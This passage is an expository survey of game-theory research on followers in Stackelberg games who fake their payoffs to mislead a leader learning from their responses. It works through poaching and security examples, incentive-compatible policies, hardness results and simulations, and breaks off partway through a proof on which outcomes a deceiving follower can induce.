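# Followers who fake their payoffs to manipulate a leader who is learning them

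## Commitment, learning from responses, and why a follower might lie

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then picks the action that gives him the highest payoff. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm able to fix its output in advance has an advantage over a rival that must react to it. Computer scientists later built this idea into security software, including the system that places road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport.

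To work out her best commitment, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. If she does not know them, she can infer them from his responses to different strategies. But a follower who notices this has a reason to respond as if his payoffs were different. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gave this behaviour its name, and researchers have since studied how much the follower can gain from it and what the leader can do about it.

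### What commitment is worth

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) illustrates the leader's advantage with a small game. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both move at once, she plays Up, because Up gives her more than Down whichever column he picks. He foresees this and plays Left, and she gets 2. If she instead commits to Down before he moves, his better reply is Right, and she gets 3. She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, a choice of actions by fixed probabilities. If she plays Up with probability p, Left gives him p and Right gives him 1 − p, so he plays Right as long as p is at most 0.5. Her payoff when he plays Right is 3 + p,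 so she chooses p = 0.5 and gets 3.5.

The follower must see the probabilities but not the row drawn. If he saw the row before choosing, he would play Left against Up and Right against Down, and the leader's average payoff would fall to 2.5.

At p = 0.5 exactly, he is indifferent between the columns, and the figure of 3.5 assumes that he chooses the one she prefers. She can do almost as well without this assumption, because at p = 0.49 he strictly prefers Right and she gets 3.49. This is the usual defence of the convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under that convention, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in finite games a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone).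 The leader must be able to mix for this result to hold, since a player who commits to heads in matching pennies loses.

The leader commits to a mixed strategy x, and the follower responds with an action j. Her expected payoff is u^L(x, j) and his is u^F(x, j). An action is a best response to x if no other action gives him a higher expected payoff against x, and BR(x) is the set of his best responses. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) is a pair (x, j) in which j belongs to BR(x) and no other pair (y, k), with k in BR(y), gives the leader a higher payoff. She can easily find an SSE if she knows both sets of payoffs. For each follower action, she solves a linear program to find her best strategy among those to which that action is a best response, and then she picks the strategy with the highest payoff.

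One other quantity needs no knowledge of him at all. The maximin value is the most the leader can guarantee herself whatever the follower does:

M = max over x of ( min over j of u^L(x, j) )

In the game above, M is 2, the leader's payoff if she plays Up and expects the worst. Her SSE payoff is 3.5. Information about the follower can therefore raise her payoff by at most 1.5, and she risks losing that gain if the information is false.

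### Learning from responses

The follower's payoffs enter the definition of the SSE only through BR(x), so the leader does not need to learn the payoffs themselves. She only needs to know which action he takes against each of her strategies, which she can observe.

In the two-by-two game, the leader needs to learn only one number, the value of p at which the follower switches from Right to Left. She tries p = 0 and sees Right, tries p = 1 and sees Left, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining interval. Each of these further queries, where a query is one commitment and one observed response, halves the interval.

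In larger games, the leader runs the same search in more dimensions. The strategies against which the follower prefers a given action form a convex region, and the regions meet at flat boundaries where he is indifferent between two actions. In Letchford and colleagues' method, the leader samples strategies at random until she has a point in each region. She then takes two points that drew different responses and repeatedly halves the line between them until she finds a boundary. A few more searches very close to that point give the boundary's direction. Once she has all the boundaries, she solves the linear programs to find the best strategy to commit to.

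Most work since then has tried to reduce the number of queries. Random sampling is slow when some region is very small, and in security games, where a defender spreads limited resources over many targets, the number of ways to assign the resources grows exponentially. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) avoids this by searching over the probability that each target is protected, which takes a number of queries polynomial in the size of the game. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) replaces random sampling with a check of the regions' corner points. For a security game with n targets and payoffs written in L bits, this cuts the number of queries from roughly n^6.5·L to roughly n³·L. The paper also proves that in some general Stackelberg games every algorithm needs exponentially many queries. *The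 Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) presents a game in which the method of Peng and colleagues fails even though all its assumptions hold, and gives an algorithm that needs none of those assumptions, including control over how the follower breaks ties.

All four algorithms take the follower's honesty for granted. Peng and colleagues, like Bacchiocchi and colleagues, model him as an oracle: the leader submits a strategy and gets back his true best response. Letchford and colleagues are more explicit about why this might be wrong. To rule out a follower who misleads the leader over time, they suppose either that a fresh follower with the same payoffs arrives in every round, or that the follower is myopic and cares only about the round he is in. Either assumption does the job, since nobody gives up money today to shape a commitment he will never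 face. Blum and colleagues concede that the approach "may be questionable when the attacker is a terrorist", though they think it perfectly reasonable for a smuggler. (It is not obvious why. A smuggler who works the same border every week has plenty of reason to care what the patrols learn.)

Some later work loosens the assumption. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) lets the leader learn from responses that are only approximately best. This protects her against small errors, a much weaker guarantee than protection against a follower who errs on purpose. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies the follower whom Letchford and colleagues assumed away, who plays many rounds and may choose worse actions now so that the leader learns the wrong thing.

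### A lie worked through

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two rows and two columns to show how much such a follower could gain. Each cell again gives the leader's payoff first, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that only the follower knows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, a |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 0, a |

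Column 2 works like walking away, because he gets a for certain and she gets nothing. In column 1, she wants row 1 and he wants row 2.

Let x be the probability that she puts on row 1. His expected payoff from column 1 is then 1 − x, and he accepts it as long as 1 − x is at least a. She gets x if he accepts and 0 if he does not, so she chooses the largest x he will accept, which is 1 − a. With a = 0.2, the SSE puts probability 0.8 on row 1, which gives her 0.8 and him 0.2, the same as he would get by walking away.

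Suppose the follower responds throughout as if a were 0.9, taking column 1 only when x is 0.1 or less. The leader concludes that he won't take column 1 at any higher x, so she commits to x = 0.1 and gets 0.1. His true payoff from column 1 at that commitment is 0.9. The lie multiplies his payoff by 4.5 and divides hers by 8.

He could claim even more than 0.9. The closer his claim is to 1, the closer his payoff gets to 1 and hers to 0, which is her maximin value M in this game. But he must claim less than 1, because against a follower with a = 1 the leader earns nothing whatever she does. Every commitment would then be equally good for her, and she might choose one that is bad for him. He also has to know her payoffs to choose his claim well, and Birmpas and colleagues assume that he does.

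Lying lowers the follower's payoff while the leader is still learning. Suppose she searches by halving, starting from x = 0.5. The table compares an honest follower with a = 0.2 to one with the same true payoffs who acts as if a were 0.9.

| Query | Honest: x she tries | Honest: his choice and payoff | Lying: x she tries | Lying: his choice and true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | column 1, 0.50 | 0.5 | column 2, 0.20 |
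| 2 | 0.75 | column 1, 0.25 | 0.25 | column 2, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.875 | column 2, 0.20 | 0.125 | column 2, 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | column 2, 0.20 | 0.0625 | column 1, 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.78125 | column 1, 0.22 | 0.09375 | column 1, 0.91 |

The liar gives up 0.3 at the first query by refusing column 1, and 0.675 at the third. A myopic follower would never do this, which is why assuming myopia protects the leader. But the liar is ahead in total by the fourth query, because his refusals have pushed her search toward strategies that favor him. Once she commits to x = 0.1, he can respond honestly, because his true payoff there is 0.9 from column 1 and only 0.2 from the alternative.

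### Why the lie leaves no trace

In imitative deception, a follower consistently responds as a follower with other payoffs would, so that the leader learns the false payoffs. Gan and colleagues call each complete set of payoffs that the leader thinks the follower might have a "type", and the deceiver imitates a type other than his own.

Suppose that the follower with a = 0.2 refuses column 1 at x = 0.5 and is honest after that. Her search approaches 0.5 from below and settles there, so he gets 0.5 instead of the 0.2 that honesty would have brought. But if she double-checks at x = 0.6, he honestly answers column 1, and his answers are now column 1 at 0.25, column 2 at 0.5 and column 1 again at 0.6. The difference between his payoffs from the two columns is linear in x, so his preference can switch only once as x rises. No payoffs fit all three answers, so she knows that at least one of them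 was false.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes the standard model of random error, quantal response, in which the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's payoff and λ measures how rational the player is. With λ = 5, the follower with a = 0.2 who faces x = 0.5 picks column 1 about 82% of the time and column 2 the rest. If the leader repeats the query often enough, she can distinguish him from the imitator, who picks column 2 every time.

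Older work also covers deception by the leader, usually a defender who knows things the attacker does not. Gan and colleagues point out that their model reverses this, because the follower holds the private information and decides what his behaviour will reveal.

The leader cannot detect the imitator from his responses, because they all fit a single payoff table. She has only a list of the strategies she tried and the actions he took, and an honest follower with a = 0.9 would have produced the same list. No statistical test on that list can tell the two followers apart, and more queries would only locate the false threshold more precisely.

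A follower who improvises a convenient pattern of responses has no such protection, as Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) noted in an earlier version of their paper. The leader may catch him if the set of her strategies that draw a given action is not convex. Even if every such set is convex, the pattern may not fit any payoff table. In their example, each side has three actions. The follower plays his action 1 whenever the leader puts at least half her probability on her own action 1; otherwise he plays 2 or 3, according to which of her actions 2 and 3 is likelier. At the strategy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), all three of his actions tie. At (1/2, 0, 1/2), his actions 1 and 3 tie and beat 2. Expected payoffs are linear in her probabilities, so after an equal step the other way, to (1/2, 1/2, 0), 1 and 3 must still tie, but 2 must beat both. The pattern instead has 1 and 2 tied there, so no payoff table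 can produce it. A follower avoids all such contradictions by choosing a false table first and then responding as if it were true.

The leader can still detect the lie using knowledge that does not come from his responses. If she is sure that nobody in his position could get 0.9 by walking away, she can reject his claim however consistently he acts on it. Gan and colleagues therefore start with a leader who has a short list of possible types and a probability for each, and a follower, in their case a poacher, who can imitate only types on the list.

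## A poacher who can pass for another type, and a defender who plans for it

Gan and colleagues give their defender two conservation areas and only enough rangers to patrol one at a time. A poacher picks one area to attack. His payoffs depend on the black-market prices of wildlife products, which change over the year, so in any season he is one of two types, A or B. The defender knows both types' payoffs, which she could have learned by surveying past prices, and thinks the types equally likely. She does not know which type she faces this season.

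Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then type A's, then type B's.

| | He attacks area 1 | He attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **She patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **She patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

The types differ only in how much they value a successful attack. Type A gets 3 from attacking area 1 when it is unguarded and 1/3 from attacking area 2 when it is unguarded, while type B gets 1 from either.

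Let x be the probability that the defender patrols area 1. Type A expects 3 − 4x from attacking area 1 and 4x/3 − 1 from attacking area 2. Both are 0 at x = 3/4, and below that he prefers area 1. She gets 2x − 1 when he attacks area 1, so her best commitment against him is x = 3/4, which gives her 1/2. Type B expects 1 − 2x from area 1 and 2x − 1 from area 2, so he switches at x = 1/2. That is also her best commitment against him, and it gives her 0 if he attacks area 1.

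If poachers are honest, the defender can identify the type she faces with one query at x = 3/5, where type A attacks area 1 and type B attacks area 2. She then plays the right commitment for that type each season and averages 1/4.

But type A can also attack area 2 at x = 3/5. He gets −0.2 in that round instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.8. The defender takes him for type B and commits to x = 1/2. He then attacks area 1, as a real type B would, and gets 1 per round instead of the 0 he would get by being honest. One such round more than makes up for the loss. Type B has no reason to imitate type A, because he would have to attack area 1 at x = 3/4, which gives him −1/2. So the defender sees what looks like a type B every season, and her average payoff is 0.

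### Taking away the incentive

The defender can fix this by getting type B to attack area 2 instead of area 1. She still plays x = 3/4 against type A and x = 1/2 against type B. At x = 1/2, type B is indifferent because he gets 0 from either area, so she can make him prefer area 2 by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time.

Type A does mind, because to pass for type B he now has to attack area 2. At x = 1/2 this gives him half of 1/3 minus half of 1, which is −1/3. Honesty gives him 0, so he is honest.

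| | Her payoff from type A | Her payoff from type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types honest | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Type A passes for type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type B attacks area 2 | 1/2 | −0.005 | 1/4 − 1/400 |

The defender still loses 1/400 on average after the repair, because catching a poacher in area 2 is worth 0.99 to her instead of 1. This lowers her payoff by 0.005 in type B's seasons, which are half of all seasons. She can't recover the full 1/4, because that would require type B to attack area 1 at x = 1/2, which is what type A wants to copy.

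Models usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Here the defender does better when a tie goes against her, because no poacher wants to pose as another type to get the outcome she likes less.

She also has to commit to her plan before she learns anything. Once she believes she faces type B, she could gain 0.005 by tilting her patrols the other way and drawing him to area 1. If type A expects her to do that, passing for type B is worth 1 to him again.

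The defender could instead ignore the poacher's behaviour and choose the single strategy that does best on average against both types. In this game that strategy is x = 1/2, where both types attack area 1 and she gets 0, the same as when she trusts the poacher's behaviour. At x = 3/4 she would get 1/2 from type A and −0.5025 from type B, which is slightly worse on average.

### How much a lie can cost, and when it helps

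A leader who trusts the follower can lose almost all of its payoff. In this second game from the same paper, each cell again lists the payoffs of the leader, type A and type B, in that order. The two types are equally likely, and ε is a very small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0.8, 1 | ε, 1, 0.8 |

Type A prefers column 2 whatever the leader does, and type B prefers column 1. A trusting leader therefore plays row 2 against type A, earning ε, and row 1 against type B, earning 1. But an honest type B gets only 0.2. If he pretends to be type A, the leader plays row 2, he plays column 2, and he gets 0.8. The leader then earns ε against both types.

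Suppose instead that she plays row 1 against both types. Type B then gains nothing by lying, so he plays column 1 and she gets 1 from him. She gets 0 from type A, so her average is 1/2. That is 0.5/ε times what she earned by trusting the followers, a ratio that grows without limit as ε shrinks. A single strategy was worth nothing in the poaching game, but here it gets her within ε/2 of what she would earn against honest followers.

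A lie can also help both sides. Gan and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader commits first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An honest follower defects whatever the leader does, so she defects too, and both get −2. In their account, the follower convinces her that mutual cooperation gives him 1 instead of −1. She then feels safe committing to cooperate, and both get −1.

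This works if she can only commit to a single action. If she can randomize, she does better to answer that claim by cooperating half the time, which is just enough to keep a follower with those payoffs cooperating. She then gets −1/2, and the liar gets −2, no more than he got by being honest. To do better, he needs a more modest lie. If he claims that mutual cooperation pays him 0, she has to cooperate with certainty to keep him cooperating, and both get −1.

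Either way, the leader benefits only because the follower actually cooperates. If she cooperates, his true best response is to defect, which would give him 0 and her −3.

### Policies and incentive compatibility

The general model has a finite set of types Θ. The leader knows the payoffs of every type and the probability π_θ of meeting type θ. Before play starts, she announces a policy that assigns each type θ an outcome, which consists of a mixed strategy x_θ for her and an action j_θ for the follower. The action j_θ must be a best response to x_θ for type θ. If the follower has several best responses, the leader picks the one she wants, as the defender did with type B.

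The follower looks through the policy and passes for whichever type has the outcome he likes best. Writing u_θ for the payoffs of type θ:

r(θ) = the type β in Θ with the highest u_θ(x_β, j_β)

Her payoff = Σ_θ π_θ · u^L(x_r(θ), j_r(θ))

Gan and colleagues call the choice of r(θ) a report. In some applications the follower reports a type directly to the leader. In others, reporting a type means responding as that type would during a learning phase until the leader is convinced. In both cases a follower who reports β must also take the action j_β, and this requirement made the repair in the poaching game work.

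A policy is incentive compatible if no type gains by passing for another:

u_θ(x_θ, j_θ) ≥ u_θ(x_β, j_β) for all types θ and β

The best incentive-compatible policy is always at least as good for the leader as the best single strategy against the whole mix of types, known as the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. Let x* be that single strategy, and let j_θ be type θ's best response to it. Suppose the leader's policy assigns (x*, j_θ) to each type θ. A follower of type θ who reports β still faces x* and changes only his own action, from j_θ to j_β. He can't gain from this, because j_θ was already his best response to x*. The policy is therefore incentive compatible and earns the leader exactly what the single strategy does, so the best incentive-compatible policy earns at least as much. In the poaching game, it earns 1/4 − 1/400, while the best single strategy earns 0.

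Insisting on incentive compatibility may leave the leader worse off, because the revelation principle fails here. In many problems of this kind, if people lie in a predictable way, the designer can build their lies into the scheme and give each person directly what he would have got by lying. That doesn't always work here, because an honest follower has to be given one of his own best responses, while a liar takes an action that suits the type he is imitating.

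Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the leader thinks the follower might be either the ordinary type or one who really does get 1 from mutual cooperation. No incentive-compatible policy can make the ordinary type cooperate, because defecting is always better for him, so she gets at most −2 from him. If her policy doesn't have to be incentive-compatible, she can offer to cooperate half the time with anyone who claims to be the other type and then cooperates. The ordinary type gets −2 from this offer and −2 from honesty, so a slightly better offer is enough to make him lie. She then gets about −1/2 from him. His lie gains her about 1.5 because it commits him to cooperating, which he would never otherwise do.

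### Why the best policy is hard to find

When followers are honest, the leader only has to solve a few linear programs for each type. She can't treat the types separately when followers can lie, because a follower of any type might imitate another type to get the outcome her policy gives that type.

Gan and colleagues prove that this makes the problem very hard in general. Their proof relies on maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set even 1/N^(1−ε) times the largest size on every graph with N nodes, for any small constant ε > 0.

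They turn any graph into a Stackelberg game as follows. Each node v becomes a follower type, and all types are equally likely. The follower has three actions, and the leader gets 1 if he plays action 1 and 0 otherwise. For each node v the leader has two actions, a_v and b_v. Type v's payoffs are 0 except in these cases:

- Action 3 pays him 1 against everything except a_v.
- Action 2 pays him 1 against b_v.
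- Action 1 pays him 0.5 against a_w, if w is a neighbour of v.

The leader wants as many types as possible to play action 1. Type v does so only if she plays a_v for certain, and he then gets 0. Otherwise action 3 is better for him. Suppose she tries this with two neighbours, v and w. Type w gets 0 if he is honest. If he passes for type v, he plays action 1 against a_v and gets 0.5, because v is his neighbour. So he lies, and the policy is not incentive compatible.

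The types that play action 1 under an incentive-compatible policy therefore form an independent set. Conversely, any independent set gives such a policy: the leader plays a_v against each type in the set and b_v against the rest, who take action 2 and get a payoff of 1. On a graph of three nodes in a line, for example, the leader earns 2/3 by getting the two end types to play action 1. Finding her best policy is the same as finding the largest independent set, so no fast algorithm can guarantee her a fraction 1/|Θ|^(1−ε) of the best payoff, where |Θ| is the number of types.

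If the leader doesn't require incentive compatibility, this construction fails because followers can now lie. Gan and colleagues instead add a type that never occurs. The leader gets 1 when a follower reports this type and 0 otherwise, so she earns something only from followers who lie. The payoffs are set so that the types of two neighbouring nodes never both want to lie, which means the number of liars is again the size of an independent set. The bound is almost the same, 1/(|Θ|−1)^(1−ε), with the −1 accounting for the extra type.

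A simple algorithm comes close to these bounds. For each type, the leader computes the policy that earns her the most from that type alone. She then uses whichever of these policies earns the most, weighted by how likely its type is. Her best possible payoff is a sum of |Θ| parts, one for each type, and the largest part is at least 1/|Θ| of the sum. The algorithm therefore guarantees her 1/|Θ| of the optimum, provided that she first shifts her payoffs so that none is negative. With 50 types the guarantee is only 2%, but the hardness result means that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more on every game.

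These results describe the worst case. When there are only a few types, the leader can find the exact optimum by brute force. For each way of assigning an action and a reported type to every follower type, she solves a linear program. With n actions and an incentive-compatible policy, there are at most n^|Θ| combinations, so 10 actions and 5 types require at most 100,000 linear programs. If she allows lying, she must also try every way the types might report, which multiplies that number by 5^5 = 3,125. Gan and colleagues wrote both versions as a single mixed integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which standard software can usually solve without trying every combination.

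### Randomising over outcomes

The leader can do better with a randomised policy, under which a report leads to a lottery over outcomes instead of a single one. This helps even though she already randomises her patrols and a mixture of mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy, because each outcome in the lottery comes with its own follower action.

The example is another poaching game, in which the poacher is one of three equally likely types. The defender gets 1 if she patrols the area he attacks and −1 if she doesn't. The table shows the three types' payoffs, in the order θ*, A, B.

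| | He attacks area 1 | He attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **She patrols area 1** | −1, 0, −2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **She patrols area 2** | 1, 1, 0 | −1, −2, 0 |

Type A wants to attack area 1 and type B wants to attack area 2. If they were honest, the defender would patrol area 1 against A and area 2 against B, and get 1 from each. Type θ* has payoffs opposite to hers, so the best she can get from him is 0, by patrolling each area half the time. Her average against honest poachers is 2/3.

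The defender can't reach this with one outcome per type. Whatever outcome she chooses for θ*, he attacks an area that she patrols at most half the time. Suppose it is area 1. Then type A can pass for θ*, attack area 1 and get at least 1/2. To keep type A honest, she would have to give him at least 1/2 as well, and he can only get that by attacking area 1 when she patrols it at most half the time, which gives her nothing. If θ* attacks area 2 instead, the same argument applies to type B. So she earns a positive amount from at most one type, and her average is at most 1/3.

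Now suppose she flips a coin when someone reports θ*. She still patrols each area half the time, except for a very slight tilt that steers him to area 1 on heads and area 2 on tails. Type θ* doesn't care, since he gets 0 either way. If type A passes for θ*, he gets 1/2 on heads and −1 on tails, an average of −1/4, which is worse than the 0 he gets from honesty. Type B's payoffs are the mirror image, so he also averages −1/4. Everyone is therefore honest, and she gets the full 2/3.

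The same trick slightly improves the repair in the first poaching game, where the defender sent type B to area 2 every time, losing 0.005 each time. If she instead sends type B to area 1 one time in four, a type A who passes for type B gets 1/4 · 1 − 3/4 · 1/3 = 0, which is still no better than honesty. Her average loss from the repair falls from 1/400 to 3/1600.

Randomised policies are also easier to compute, as long as the leader requires incentive compatibility. She never needs more than one outcome per follower action for each type. If two outcomes in a lottery lead to the same action, she can replace them with their average without changing anyone's expected payoff. The action is still a best response because the strategies that draw it form a convex set. A policy is therefore a finite list of numbers. If an outcome has probability p and her strategy in it is x, payoffs depend on the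 product px, which she can treat as a single variable. The problem is then linear in p and px, and one linear program finds the best policy.

If she lets types lie, she still has to decide which type reports what. That choice is not linear, and the hardness result returns.

| | One outcome per type | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive compatible** | Hard to approximate much better than 1/\|Θ\| | Easy, by one linear program |
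| **Lying allowed** | Hard to approximate much better than 1/\|Θ\| | Hard to approximate much better than 1/\|Θ\| |

All three hard cases become tractable when the number of types is small and fixed.

### What happened in random games

It is easy to build games in which deception is a disaster, and harder to tell how often that happens. Gan and colleagues tried to find out by simulation. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, and then made the follower more hostile by mixing in the negative of the leader's payoffs:

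new follower payoff = (1 − α) · old follower payoff − α · leader's payoff

With α = 0 the two players' payoffs are unrelated, and with α = 1 they are exactly opposed. Most games had 5 types, with random probabilities, and 5 or 10 actions per player. The researchers averaged results over 50 games at each setting and expressed the leader's payoff as a share of what she would earn if followers were honest.

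Their policies did much better than the best single strategy, and came very close to the honest benchmark even when they had to be incentive compatible. When lying was allowed, the best policies beat the honest benchmark in almost all experiments. This is the same effect as in the prisoner's dilemma, where a follower who passes for someone else has to take actions he would otherwise refuse.

More awkwardly, a leader who believed whatever followers told her also did well, usually earning nearly as much as one who faced honest followers. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Gan and colleagues noted that she sometimes earned more. Their explanation is that in a random game, there is no particular reason for a lie that helps the follower to hurt the leader, so the harmful and helpful lies roughly cancel out on average.

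The effect of α fits this explanation. The approaches differed most when α was around 0.5, where the poacher is hostile enough for his lies to hurt the defender, but she is still unsure exactly what he wants. When α is near 0, the two have little conflict, so a lie that helps him is less likely to hurt her. When α is near 1, every type's payoffs are close to the negative of hers, so the types are nearly identical and imitating another one changes little.

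As the number of actions grew, the differences between the approaches shrank quickly, except that the single strategy stayed behind. As the number of types grew to 50, naive trust earned less and less, while the payoff from the best randomised incentive-compatible policy fell much more slowly. That policy could still be computed at that size, whereas some of the others did not finish within an hour.

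The best policies clearly outperformed naive trust only when the researchers made the types more different from each other. They generated half of the types with α = 0.5 and the other half with a different value, so the follower could choose to imitate a more hostile or a less hostile type. This is closer to the poaching example than drawing all the types in the same way.

I would not take the good results for naive trust as reassurance about security, because the random games have no structure that makes one side's gain the other's loss at each target. Gan and colleagues expect deception to be both more common and more harmful in security games. The simulations do show that a leader in an ordinary, loosely competitive setting might reasonably decide that deception isn't worth guarding against.

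They also tested whether their policies depend too heavily on ties, a natural concern given how the poaching repair works. They required the follower to prefer the leader's intended action and report by at least some margin, and measured how much of her payoff she kept. Follower payoffs run from −1 to 1, and each figure is an average over 100 games.

| Policy | Margin up to 0.001 | Margin 0.01 | Margin 0.1 |
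|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome per type | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| One outcome per type, incentive compatible | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Randomised | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Randomised, incentive compatible | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Randomised, incentive compatible, 50 types and 20 actions each | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

So she can make the follower's preference strict without losing much, as long as the margin is small. A margin of 0.1 lowers her payoff considerably, and a few games had no policy that satisfied it. The researchers included it for illustration and say that nobody would use so large a margin in practice. That is fair if the follower can calculate precisely, but against a poacher who misjudges his own payoffs by 5 or 10 percent, she might need a margin of about that size.

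### What the defender must know

The model assumes that the leader knows how likely each type is. This hardly matters in the poaching game, where the repaired policy earns her 0.5q − 0.005(1 − q) if type A has probability q. That is better than the 0 she gets from trust as long as q is more than about 1%. In general, though, the best policy depends on these probabilities, because she is trading losses on one type against gains on another. Gan and colleagues suggest that a leader who doesn't know the probabilities might plan for the worst case. Learning them from the followers' behaviour would be harder, since in the poaching game a trusting defender would conclude from her records that type A doesn't exist.

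The model also assumes a finite list of types, so the follower can easily find the best one to imitate by checking each in turn. Gan and colleagues did not know how he should choose his lie when the types form a continuous range, with each payoff taking any value in some interval. Later work answers this for a follower who can claim any payoffs. With a finite list, the leader has to list the types reliably, because if she leaves one out, she has no outcome designed for it.

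### Whether the follower must keep up the act

The most important assumption is that a follower who passes for type B has to keep acting as type B after the leader has finished learning. In the poaching game, type A stays honest only because passing for type B would require him to attack area 2. If he can stop acting as type B once the defender has committed, he passes for type B, faces x = 1/2, attacks area 1 and gets 1, so the repair fails.

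The repaired policy now does worse than no policy. Type B can also stop pretending when he attacks, which gives him a new reason to lie. If he passes for type A, he faces x = 3/4, attacks area 2 and gets 1/2. Each type claims to be the other, so the defender gets 0 from type A and about −0.5 from type B, an average of about −0.25.

No policy gives the defender more than 0 in this game. To earn anything from type A, she must patrol area 1 against him with some probability x above 1/2, which gives her at most 2x − 1. But type B can get the same strategy by imitating type A, then attack area 2, which gives him 2x − 1. Her loss is slightly larger than his gain because catching him in area 2 gives her only 0.99, so she loses at least as much to type B as she earns from type A. She can get 0 by playing x = 1/2 against everyone.

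The three-type game ends the same way. Type A always wants area 1 as lightly guarded as possible and type B wants the same for area 2, so each picks the offered strategy that suits him best. The defender loses to one type what she gains from the other, and her best average payoff falls from 2/3 to 0. In both examples, a policy did better than a single strategy only because the follower had to keep acting like the type he was imitating.

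Gan and colleagues left this question for later work in 2019, and guessed that a policy would still guarantee the leader at least what she earns from the best single strategy. They were right, and the earlier proof works almost unchanged. If she plays the same strategy whatever the follower reports, he gains nothing by lying, whether or not he goes on to act as the type he reported.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, took up the question in a broader model, in which one party reports a private type and then does whatever is best for him. The condition for honesty becomes stricter. Let p_j^θ be the probability that a report of θ leads to the outcome with strategy x_j^θ and action j. Then for every pair of types θ and β:

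Σ_j p_j^θ · u_θ(x_j^θ, j) ≥ Σ_j p_j^β · max_k u_θ(x_j^β, k)

The left side is what type θ gets from being honest. The right side is what he gets by passing for β and then choosing his own best action k against each strategy. If he had to keep acting as β would, the right side would have j in place of the maximum over k. The maximum is never smaller, so any policy that is incentive compatible when followers can choose their own best action is also incentive compatible when they must keep acting as the type they claim to be. The leader can therefore do no better when followers are free to choose.

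The researchers prove that finding the best policy is no harder, however. The leader can still compute the best randomised policy in polynomial time, and with one strategy per type she still can't guarantee a fraction 1/|Θ|^(1−ε) of the best payoff. The researchers also found a similar pattern in two related problems. When an employer designs contracts for a worker whose ability is hidden, the best menu of randomised contracts is easy to compute, but the best menu of fixed contracts is not. In persuasion, where a sender decides what to reveal to a receiver whose type she doesn't know, she can easily compute the best private signals, tailored to the type he reports, but not the best public signal, which is the same for everyone.

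Which version applies depends on what the leader can still see and do after she commits. If the defender keeps watching, a poacher posing as type B reveals his lie in the first round by attacking area 1 when type B would prefer area 2, and she can change her patrols. If her commitment is final, she learns that he lied but can't respond. The other applications that Gan and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper seem closer to the second case. They mention an employer who offers a menu of contracts, and an online course that sets different exams for different kinds of student. A student who pretends to be weak to get an easier exam has no reason to keep pretending once he has the exam.

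## A follower free to claim any payoffs

In Gan and colleagues' model, the poacher can only imitate a type on the defender's list. A leader with no such list has to accept any payoff table that fits the follower's responses, so the follower can choose among infinitely many false ones. Birmpas and colleagues worked out exactly which outcomes he can reach this way, and how he can find the best one for himself without searching through payoff tables. They assume that he knows the leader's payoffs and that she treats his responses as truthful.

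### How far a threat can push her

In the two-by-two game with rows Up and Down, if the follower is honest, he gets 0.5 and the leader gets 3.5. If the leader plays Up with probability p, she gets 3 + p when the follower answers Right and 1 + p when he answers Left.

He would rather she played Down for certain, because he would then get 1 from Right. Suppose he answers Right only when p = 0, and Left otherwise. She gets 3 by playing Down and at most 2 from any other commitment, so she plays Down. She has no reason in her records to doubt him, because a follower who got 1 from Left against Up, and 0 from every other combination, would give the same answers if he broke the tie at p = 0 in her favour.

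No threat of this kind could make her accept 1.5, since she can play Up and get at least 2 however he answers. That 2 is her maximin value M, and Birmpas and colleagues prove that it is the only limit on what he can do. An outcome (x, j), a strategy for her and an action for him, is inducible if some false payoffs would make it the SSE. Their theorem is:

(x, j) is inducible exactly when u^L(x, j) ≥ M

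If u^L(x, j) is below M, no false payoffs can make (x, j) the SSE. The leader has a maximin strategy that gives her at least M against every action of the follower, including the one his false payoffs lead him to take, so she prefers it to x.

For the other direction, suppose u^L(x, j) is at least M and let the follower respond as follows:

- Against x, he plays j.
- Against any other strategy y, he plays whichever action is worst for her, the k with the lowest u^L(y, k).

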